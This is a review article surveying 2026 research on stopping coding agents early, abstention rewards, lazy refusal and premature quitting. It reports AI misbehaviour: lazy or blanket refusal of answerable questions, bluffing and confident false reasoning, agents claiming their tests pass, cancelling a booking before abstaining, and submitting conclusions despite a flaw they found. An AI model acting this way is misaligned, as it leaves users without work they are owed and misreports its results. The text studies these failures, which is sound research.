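Long episodes of coding agents use a lot of compute. An agent may read files, edit code and run commands for dozens of steps before hidden tests check whether it has fixed a bug. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ended every training episode after 40 steps and gave the unfinished work a score they call Contextual Early Reward.

The score came from a task-specific list of weighted criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug or found the right module. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the criteria in advance by comparing old runs with known test results. During training, a judge model applied them to a group of unfinished runs on the same task. Each run's advantage was its score minus the group's mean, much as in Dr. GRPO.

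The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects. They repeated this with three different splits and tested the models on complete runs:

| Training | Solved on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full runs, rewarded by the tests | 49.7% |
| Full runs, rewarded by the tests, learning from the first 40 steps only | 49.8% |
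| Runs cut at 40 steps, rewarded by early scores | 51.6% |

Learning only from the first 40 steps, without the early scores, neither helped nor hurt (third row), so the gain of almost two points in the last row probably came from the scores. That gain is uncertain, because the error margins of about one point don't include variation between training runs. The reduction in tokens is clearer, as training with early scores used 52.7% fewer, counting the judge's.

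The early scores predicted the test results poorly. When two runs had different results, the scores ranked them correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores may have worked as a reward because they could distinguish runs that the tests could not. In 34% of groups, the full runs all passed or all failed, so the tests gave no basis for comparison, whereas the judge left only 10% of groups unranked.

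The method still needs complete runs, because the criteria came from runs that had been finished and tested. The 52.7% doesn't count the resources used to produce those runs. The method also rewards a model for looking promising at step 40. Tests on complete runs showed no sign that the model had learned to start well and finish badly, but longer training would give it more opportunity to exploit the criteria.

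Yao and colleagues also used early scores to choose among unfinished attempts by models they did not train. Here the criteria drew on experience from other tasks. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, they compared attempts every 20 steps and completed only the most promising. This solved 64.8% of the tasks, compared with 63.4% for the best method that compared eight finished attempts, and used 15% of the tokens. Choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have solved 76.2%.

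### StopLoss: learning from how runs ended

A person who runs a single coding agent has no group of attempts to compare, so a monitor must predict from the run itself whether it will fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished runs to make this prediction.

The training data consists of finished runs cut into short windows, each containing the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results. Every window from a run that failed its tests gets the label "abort". Windows from successful runs get "continue", or "deliver" if they come from the last two steps. The labels are noisy for any single run, because a run may have been fine at step 5 and gone wrong at step 30, yet its step-5 window still gets "abort". Over 61,315 windows, however, a model can learn which signs precede failure more often than success.

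In use, the monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. Five trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model each give a probability for "abort", and the run ends if the average reaches a threshold. A check costs about $0.00024 because each model outputs a single probability instead of writing text.

To set the threshold for runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers recorded the highest score that each of 90 successful runs received at any check. They aimed to stop no more than 5% of successes, or at most four of the 90, so they placed the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. They set a separate threshold for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same way.

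### The break-even condition

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. A monitor that costs three cents per run stops 20 failing runs and three that would have succeeded, all halfway through. This saves $11.50 of computation, and the monitor costs $3, so the total falls to $91.50 for 57 successes. Each success now costs $1.61, so the monitor barely pays for itself. If it wrongly stopped six runs instead of three, the total would be $90 for 54 successes, or $1.67 each, the same as without the monitor.

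In general, let $C$ be the cost of completing every run and $S$ the number of successes. The monitor avoids a fraction $g$ of that cost, adds a fraction $m$ for its own checks and loses a fraction $r$ of the successes. The cost per success changes from $C/S$ to

$$\frac{C(1-g+m)}{S(1-r)}, \quad\text{which is lower only if}\quad g > m + r.$$

In the example, $g$ is 0.115, $m$ is 0.03 and $r$ is 0.05. With six lost successes, $g$ and $m + r$ are both 0.13.

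This condition, which Liang and colleagues derive, treats a lost success as worth what an average success costs to produce. That is reasonable if one success is as good as another, for example when a laboratory is collecting correct solutions as training data. It understates the loss if someone needed that particular bug fixed. If a success is worth $v$ times its average cost, the monitor pays only if

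$$g > m + v\,r.$$

In the first version of the example, this requires $v$ to be below 1.7, so using the monitor loses money if a success is worth more than $2.83.

### What StopLoss saved

The researchers tested StopLoss on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which both agents had lower success rates. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Tasks and agent | Failures stopped | Successes lost | Cost per success kept |
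|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6% |

In the first row, StopLoss kept 99% of the successes, but the saving depends on only nine stopped runs. All 425 runs together cost $28.44, so StopLoss saved about $1.55 and lost three working fixes, or one for every 50 cents saved. Few software teams would accept that unless they could rerun the stopped tasks cheaply.

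On SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed, and kept only 72% of the successes. Cost per success still fell by 24%, because the policy spent about 55% of the original budget. By the condition above, stopping early is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 1.6 times its average cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Pro, the limit is about 4.3 times, so stopping early is worthwhile for a much wider range of success values.

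A monitor that predicts failure more accurately can still raise the cost per success. Liang and colleagues also asked large general-purpose models to judge the same windows. On SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 ranked runs better than any other monitor in the study, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. StopLoss scored 0.56. Opus 5's decisions avoided 16% of the computation, but its checks cost 45% of the original budget and it lost about 4% of the successes. By the formula, the cost per success was 1.29/0.957 times the original, an increase of about a third. On SWE-bench Pro, where each run cost more, the same judge reduced the cost per success by 26.5%.

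### Why repeated checks lose successes

A run that would succeed has to pass every check, so even rare mistakes accumulate. If each check wrongly stops 2% of these runs and the mistakes are independent, ten checks together stop $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for two checks that each pass 98% of successes. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs and 96% if they reject different ones. The number of successes lost to a series of checks therefore depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap, as well as on how often each check makes one.

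StopLoss accounts for repeated checks by setting its threshold from each run's highest score. It aimed to stop 5% of successful runs by mistake, but with the same agent and threshold it stopped 1% on Verified and 28% on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest longer runs as one cause, since the median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro. At the median, that adds one check, which would raise the loss from 1% to only about 1.3% if every check were equally risky. The monitor must also have scored successful runs on Pro more like failures, a possibility the paper also raises.

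A run can look bad for harmless reasons. StopLoss wrongly stopped one run at step 20 because the agent kept struggling to recover its terminal, although the run's final code passed the tests. It also missed a failing run in which the agent said its own tests passed and it was ready to finish.

### Reading the model's activations

Ruan and colleagues estimate the probability of failure from the language model's internal activations rather than the agent's text. They do this after each of the first six rounds, using a simple statistical model called a *linear probe*, and end the run if the estimate exceeds the threshold for that round.

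The researchers divide the permitted loss of successful runs among the six checks. They try 46,656 combinations of limits, replay past runs with each, and choose the one that saves the most tokens while keeping the required share of successes overall. A combination can skip rounds where the probe is unreliable and be stricter where it works well. The researchers tested the method with three small models on a text-based crafting game and a simulated shopping website. With a target of keeping 90% of successes, it saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, always more than the best single check.

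In the best case, stopping early saves 60% of tokens and loses 10% of successes, which reduces the tokens used per success by about 56%. Most of this reduction depends on access to the model's activations. With a target of 95%, a version that used only behavioural signs, such as error messages and output length, saved 10% on one task where the probe saved 42%. Users of closed models can't read activations, and small models in short games may fail in more recognisable ways than a strong coding agent does.

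The paper also calculates how many successful test runs a developer needs to support a claim about the share of successes a monitor keeps. If a monitor lets a share $\rho$ of successful runs finish, the chance that it stops none of $n$ such runs is $\rho^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor keeps at least 99% of successes, a developer needs this chance to be below 5% at $\rho = 0.99$, which takes 299 successful runs with none stopped. By this standard, the 90 runs behind StopLoss's GPT threshold could support a claim of at most about 97%, even if the monitor had stopped none of them.

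### Stopping in order to start again

Stopping an episode that would have succeeded matters less if the agent can try again. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor, FailFast, with a restart. FailFast has only 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task description and mainly the last eight steps. It learned from final outcomes and from tests of the agent's unfinished code, which show how much of the bug each intermediate edit had fixed.

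On SWE-bench Verified, the FailFast monitor was allowed to stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Within that limit, it stopped 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs early and saved 20.4% of the model's tokens. The monitor itself used negligible computation, so the computation per success fell by about 16%. Stopping runs based on step count alone saved 11.4% of tokens, because failing runs tend to be longer. Without retraining, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 16.0% of tokens for three other models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash.

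These savings are much larger than the 4.5% for StopLoss on the same benchmark, but the tests differ. FailFast was trained on other SWE-bench Verified tasks, while StopLoss was trained on a separate collection and had to transfer to the benchmark. StopLoss also doesn't use the task description, and FailFast caught fewer failures without it. Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds using predictions for the evaluation tasks, which helps keep losses near the limit. They report that choosing them on separate tasks made almost no difference, but StopLoss's results on Pro suggest that moving to a new benchmark might.

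When FailFast stops a run, the agent starts again with no memory of the conversation, but it can look at the code edits from the stopped run and apply or ignore them. Restarting this way, with a looser limit of 25%, raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old edits raised it to only 66.8%. Of the runs that FailFast stopped by mistake, 8.8% ended in failure with the edits and 27.5% without them, so the edits seem to have helped the agent recover from mistaken stops.

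The restarts increased total token use by 43.8%, so stopping early no longer saved tokens. Each additional solved task took about 5.6 times as many tokens as an average one. That may be worthwhile when someone needs a particular bug fixed, but not when a laboratory can move on to another task.

### What a replay leaves out

Most of these savings are estimated from finished runs. Researchers find the step at which the monitor would have stopped a run and count everything after that step as saved. This is a fair way to compare monitors, because all of them are tested on the same runs and the outcome of continuing is known, but it can mislead about how they would perform in live use.

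- **Prices.** Liang and colleagues charge the full price for text that a model has already read, although providers often give a discount on it. The discount would make the agents' runs cheaper and leave less to save. On Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, the saving disappears if monitoring costs 3.8 times as much relative to the runs.
- **Running the monitor.** The estimate for StopLoss covers computation on a graphics processor but not idle hardware or the difficulty of serving five models at once. Ruan and colleagues recovered activations from stored runs and did not measure delays or money. Live extraction would involve writing activations to storage and switching off a feature that speeds up the processing of long prompts.
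- **What happens next.** A replay ends at the stop. In practice, a user may run the task again, give it to a stronger model or do it by hand, and each has its own cost. The restarts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* are closer to live use because the second attempts were new runs.
- **Labels.** A replay counts a run as a failure if it failed the tests. Yao and colleagues cite studies showing that tests of this kind sometimes reject correct code and accept faulty code, so some "failures stopped" may have been good fixes.

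A replay also assumes that the agent behaves the same with or without a monitor. This holds if the agent never learns about the monitor, but the monitor can still affect later models, because developers often train them on successful runs. If the monitor tends to stop agents that spend a long time repairing their tools, the successful runs will contain fewer such repairs, and the next model will get less practice at recovery.

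## When do language models learn to answer, abstain or give up?

A monitor can end a failing run from outside, but a language model can also end its own attempt by writing "I don't know". This is *abstention*, declining to answer or act, usually for a fixed reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model whose probability of being right is $p$ can expect to earn

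$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

by answering. This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering falls to zero. A guess then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if it has any chance of being right, and the same reward if it has none. Training for maths and reasoning typically does not penalise wrong answers, so it gives a model no reason to abstain.

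A designer can also set the threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalising wrong answers. Adding the penalty λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, λ/(1+λ) for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 3 therefore sets the same threshold as a reward of 0.75 for abstaining. Adding a constant doesn't change which choice is best here, because every attempt receives exactly one of these rewards regardless of its length.

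The threshold describes what a model should do if it knows its chance of answering each question correctly. Training adjusts a single policy across all questions, using a few attempts at each, and may teach the model to answer nearly everything or nearly nothing.

### Turning failures into refusals

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Puzzles with more numbers are harder. The models' refusal rate was 0% at every level from three numbers to eight, except for DeepSeek-V3.2, which expressed doubt in under 1% of cases.

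The researchers call the result *futile reasoning*, meaning plausible but wrong reasoning about problems beyond a model's ability. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It gave an expression that equals 0.6 but claimed it equalled 0.3. Encouraging models to admit ignorance helped only partly. Among the hardest puzzles, Qwen3-32B refused about 30% of those it usually failed and about 10% of those it usually solved.

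Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it can reinforce only what a model does. Guan and colleagues used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. But if all of a model's attempts at a puzzle are wrong, they all receive −1, and GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

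Guan and colleagues therefore rewrite failed attempts as refusals. They keep the reasoning up to the final answer, insert a sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem", and have the model summarise how far it got. They give the rewritten attempt a reward of 0 and add it to the training batch alongside the failed original.

Suppose a group has $c$ correct attempts, $f$ wrong ones and no refusals of the model's own. Rewriting adds $f$ refusals, so the mean reward becomes $(c-f)/(c+2f)$. Before any division by the standard deviation, each refusal has an advantage of

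$$\frac{f-c}{c+2f}.$$

This is positive only if failures outnumber successes, so the rewriting keeps the threshold at 50%. With two correct attempts and six wrong ones, a refusal gets 0.29, and with six correct and two wrong, it gets −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, refusals get 0.5 and wrong answers get −0.5, so the model now learns to refuse from a group it previously learned nothing from.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. "Wrong share" is wrong answers as a percentage of all responses that were not correct. The models did not train on Sudoku.

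| Model and training | Countdown solved | Countdown refused | Countdown wrong share | Sudoku solved | Sudoku wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| 8B, reward alone | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| 8B, with rewritten refusals | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| 14B, before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
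| 14B, reward alone | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 14B, with rewritten refusals | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

On Countdown, rewriting removed nearly all wrong answers from both models and left their accuracy slightly above where it started. The habit of refusing partly transferred to Sudoku, although the larger model also solved about six percentage points fewer puzzles there. (The published Sudoku accuracy and refusal rates imply lower wrong shares than the ones in the table, falling from 80% to 32% for the smaller model and from 62% to 29% for the larger one. The improvement is large either way.)

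The results for the reward alone are harder to explain. Guan and colleagues argue that models refuse too rarely for the reward to work, but both models in this table refused some puzzles before training. The larger one learned to refuse more without rewritten examples, while the smaller one almost stopped refusing. Too few refusals may still have held back the smaller model, particularly if it seldom refused the puzzles it couldn't solve, but this can't be a barrier for every model.

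Guan and colleagues also tried supervised training on correct solutions and valid refusals. The resulting 8B model refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none, so it seems to have learned to refuse unfamiliar tasks. The model trained with rewritten refusals was more selective. Judging by its published scores, it refused about 19% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those refusals must have replaced wrong answers.

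### A race between skill and abstention

A model that does abstain during training may learn to do it too often. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. Answering and abstaining therefore had the same expected reward at a penalty of λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on either side of this value:

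| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | New problems on which the trained model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, an answer scored about −0.18 points on average at the start, so training initially favoured abstention. But the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. From then on, answering scored higher than abstaining on average, and the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model has to improve before it learns to abstain instead of trying.

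At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but it needed to reach 90% for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a problem, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO doesn't push it back towards answering.

Abstaining on hard problems wasn't the main reason the model's accuracy rose, because accuracy also rose to 79% in both runs with a penalty of 0.59, where the model hardly ever abstained.

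After training with the harshest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts, which an ideal model would have answered. With the two lowest penalties, it still answered most problems on which its earlier success rate was below the threshold. With a penalty of 2.9, it was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

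The model thus seems to have learned a general tendency to answer or abstain, which it adjusts only to a limited extent for each problem. This could happen if an update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov found this effect in a separate experiment with logic puzzles, where an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdicts on all of them by similar amounts. The maths experiment used one small model and only one run for each of the middle penalties, so the exact penalty at which abstention takes over is uncertain.

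### Paying for real improvement

A model can win this race only if its reward rises as its attempts get better. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with the logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model can collect a fixed reward by claiming without proof that the statement follows, which is a bluff if it doesn't. To claim that the statement doesn't follow, the model must list everything that does, and it earns a larger reward if the list is right.

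As in the maths experiment, the model chooses between a guaranteed reward and an attempt that may fail, but the safe option is now to bluff instead of admitting ignorance.

The researchers compared two ways of rewarding the model for its lists. Under the *checker*, a program verifies each list and rewards only correct ones. Under the *lottery*, the program rewards lists at random, regardless of their content, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward is initially the same under both, but it increases as the lists improve only under the checker.

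In one comparison, the average reward for an attempt was at first 95% of that for a bluff. All four checker runs began to bluff more but then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. In the four lottery runs, honest verdicts fell to 1% or less. Across nine such comparisons with different rewards, every lottery run collapsed, while five checker runs stayed honest and two ended in between.

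Bottman and Oblomkov use this result to design a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The trainer first gives a large reward for successful attempts, with the checker in place, and lowers it once the model succeeds often enough for attempts to be worthwhile at the lower reward. On harder puzzles, models trained with the low reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%. A model that first trained for 200 steps with rewards only for valid proofs and lists never fell below 67% under the same low reward, and ended at 78% to 82%. It also had more than twice as much training in total, so the comparison doesn't show that the schedule is the best use of a fixed training budget.

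For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it later. The highest workable penalty for the maths model was 2.34 at 70% accuracy and would be 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, at 79%. This is still far below 9.4, so the schedule would allow a higher penalty, but not an arbitrarily high one. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on the logic puzzles.

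### Giving up at any token

The rewritten refusals in Guan and colleagues' method come at the end of a complete failed attempt, after the model has used most of its tokens. Another paper with the same main title, *Knowing When to Quit* by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), lets a model abstain at any point. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $r_\bot$ for ending the attempt with a special "abstain" token.

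By the general stopping rule, the model should abstain if $r_\bot$ is greater than $C$, the expected return from continuing. Abstaining with a probability between 0 and 1 can't do better than always choosing the better option, because the expected return is a weighted average of $r_\bot$ and $C$.

$C$ is hard to calculate because it depends on when the model would abstain later. Davidov and colleagues simplify the problem by instead using the chance that the original model, which never abstains, will answer correctly given the text so far. Under their rule, a model abstains when this chance falls below $r_\bot$. With $r_\bot$ = 0.75, a model that is 90% likely to succeed after reading the question should start writing, but stop if a mistake reduces its chance to 60%.

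If the estimated chances are exact, this rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, because it stops the model, for a reward of $r_\bot$, only when continuing is worth less than that. By similar reasoning, it also earns at least as much as abstaining on every question.

But the rule can make a model abstain too soon. Suppose $r_\bot$ is 0.5 and the model has a 40% chance of success, but another 100 tokens will show whether its method works. Abstaining now gives a reward of 0.5. Continuing, and abstaining only if the method fails, gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues call this advantage the "option value of waiting".

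The simple rule is provably optimal if the original model is optimal. This condition is demanding because an optimal model would give the correct answer whenever it could. The reward also has no penalty for tokens, so waiting doesn't reduce the reward in the example. If the total penalty for the extra 100 tokens were more than 0.2 points, the model would do better to abstain immediately.

In practice, a small added network uses the language model's internal activations to estimate the chance of success at every token. It is much like the probe that Ruan and colleagues use after each round. The added network trains on finished attempts, with every token labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The language model doesn't change, so only the added network learns when to give up.

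Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Without abstention, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43% of the competition problems. When the threshold made it abstain on 90% of them, it answered 91% of the rest correctly. The best method that decided at a fixed point reached 75%. For Phi-3-mini, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the best alternative.

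To make these gains in accuracy, the models also abandon many problems they would have answered correctly. Out of 100 competition problems, Qwen answered ten and got about nine right, but it would have got 43 right by answering them all. On GSM8K, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy from 87% or 88% to 92%, but four or five of every ten abandoned attempts would have succeeded. Abstaining this way is worthwhile only if a stronger model or a person can take over the abandoned problems.

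### Lazy refusal in search agents

An agent that searches for information has another reason to give up, because refusing takes far less work than finding an answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "lazy refusal". They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require several linked facts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal earned a separate reward.

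When the agent learned to search from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. At that reward, answering is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being right. An agent trained with no refusal reward reached 49% accuracy, but the refusing agent stopped trying to answer before it could develop this skill.

The training algorithm probably made the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which normalizes rewards by the group's standard deviation. When every other attempt in the group fails, a refusal with a reward of 0.05 therefore counts as much as one with a reward of 0.5.

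Supervised training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model gave the agent some skill first, which prevented the collapse. The agent then refused 24% of questions with a refusal reward of 0.2 and 44% with a reward of 0.8. But a fixed reward sets the same threshold for easy and hard questions, and accuracy fell from 55% to 49% even at a reward of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, sets the refusal reward separately for each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that an agent trained without refusals answers the question correctly, counting any estimate below 5% as 5%. The refusal reward starts at

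$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Suppose $p$ is 0.4. With γ = 1, refusing earns 0.6, more than the 0.4 the agent can expect from answering. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns only 0.17, so the agent should answer. By this calculation, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the success rate at which answering becomes worthwhile from 50% to about 25%.

The method also corrects the reward during training. It computes an expected refusal rate μ from the estimates for all the questions in a batch. If the actual rate $\hat\mu$ is higher, the refusal reward $R$ for each question falls to

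$$R - \frac{\hat\mu-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R+1).$$

If the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the time, a refusal reward of 0.17 drops to about −0.42. If the agent refuses everything, it drops to −1. When the agent refuses too rarely, a similar formula raises the reward towards 1. The correction has to work before refusals become too common, because if the agent refuses on every attempt in a group, those attempts all still get the same reward.

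The table converts the results for agents that had the supervised training into outcomes per 1,000 questions:

| Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 |

AWA-RL made nearly as few mistakes as training with the fixed reward but answered 41 more questions correctly. It gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones than training with no refusal reward. If refusals are worth nothing, this is an improvement as long as a wrong answer does more than 15% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

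The losses may affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models often know less about minority cultures and topics in less common languages. A refusal reward that depends on a model's earlier success could lead it to refuse more questions on these subjects.

### Quitting as a safety measure

When an agent can move money or delete files, a mistaken action can be much worse than a wrong answer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents act more safely when they have permission to quit. They changed only the prompt and didn't train any models. One version allowed agents to stop at any time. A stricter version required them to stop if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless they could get that information safely.

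In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumes the first one is right and sends the Bitcoin, while with the stricter prompt it stops and asks which address to use.

The researchers ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks with each prompt, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Merely allowing agents to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The stricter prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Results for four of the models show how much the effect varied:

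| Model | Tasks quit with the stricter prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss in helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models, which gained 0.64 points in safety, lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the open models gained about 0.04. Most models also scored only around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before the change, so their scores had little room to fall.

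Some of the safety gain is automatic, because an agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points, even if it quits immediately. The tasks also favour quitting, since they deliberately leave out important details and the simulator makes failures more likely. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can stop some agents from acting recklessly on unclear instructions, but it can't show how often the same prompt would make them refuse clear ones.

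That matters because most ordinary requests may be clear. Suppose five of every 100 requests contain a hidden problem. With the stricter prompt, the agent stops on four of those five but also refuses ten of the other 95. The prompt is worthwhile only if preventing a mistake is worth more than completing 2.5 tasks. That is likely for irreversible bank transfers but less likely for calendar entries.

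### Testing both kinds of mistake

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that penalises both reckless actions and needless refusals. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one changed task, the agent is asked to summarise an approved 2024 document, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

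An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $a$ passes at most $a(1-a)$ of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, running each task once. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the 17 passed fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining when they should. The paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models. Still, its results give little reason to expect that greater general ability will solve the problem without specific training.

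In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only after it starts using its tools, so the order of its actions matters. Liu and colleagues found that some agents take an irreversible step first and abstain afterwards. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one may cancel the booking before checking for a free seat, then report that it can't complete the request, leaving the user without a flight. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it scores the agent's actions as well as its final message. A training reward based only on the message would reinforce this behaviour as a correct refusal.

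## Why do language-model agents stop too soon, and does making them continue help?

An agent that abstains ends its task openly, without an answer. An agent can also stop too soon by submitting unfinished work as though it were complete, or by waiting for a reply that never comes. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured how often agents stopped in these last two ways on 104 long programming tasks. Each agent received a written specification and an empty folder, and had to build a Python library that would pass an existing project's tests. Agents had unlimited turns and no human to answer questions.

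A stop counts as early if the agent calls "finish" in fewer than 100 turns. A run counts as unfinished if the agent never calls "finish", either because it stopped to wait for a user or because the system timed out. Three of the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Stopped early | Never called "finish" | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |
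| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |

The 100-turn cut-off is rough, since an agent might finish a small library sooner. But Qwen3-Thinking passed every test for only one library, so at least 50 of its 51 early stops left code missing or faulty.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones also stop early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro up to 2,000 turns per task on a set of difficult security tasks. The models stopped on their own before the limit in 97% and 93% of runs, although their average score was only about 3 out of 16.

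### Why an agent stops with work left

Qwen3-Thinking seems to stop early because it wrongly believes it has finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that the model concludes from its own reasoning that its code works, and so skips the testing that would show otherwise. The model ran about nine terminal commands per task, compared with 27 for Claude Sonnet 4, and never used the tool for keeping track of its plan. This fits the explanation, but a model that stops early will run fewer commands whatever its reason for stopping.

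GPT-5 more often waited for permission. It might set up the library's structure and then ask whether to proceed. The 84.5% also includes any time-outs, but these were probably rare, because none of GPT-5's runs exceeded 165 turns, while some other models' runs lasted more than 800. The rate is partly a result of the test having nobody to reply, since a person could have restarted a waiting agent with one word. Asking is right when a task leaves out an essential detail, but the benchmark's developers had checked that these specifications were complete.

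An agent may also quit because stopping scored higher in training, but run logs alone can't establish this. A fixed reply such as "please continue" can at least help identify an agent that was waiting for a response. That agent should resume, while one that treats the task as finished may only repeat that it is done.

### Reporting a flaw and stopping anyway

Some agents stop after describing what is wrong with their work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks, in which agents did everything from forming a hypothesis to reviewing their own report. Another AI system then examined the code, data, logs and reports from the 800 runs. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its review and then submitted its conclusion unrevised.

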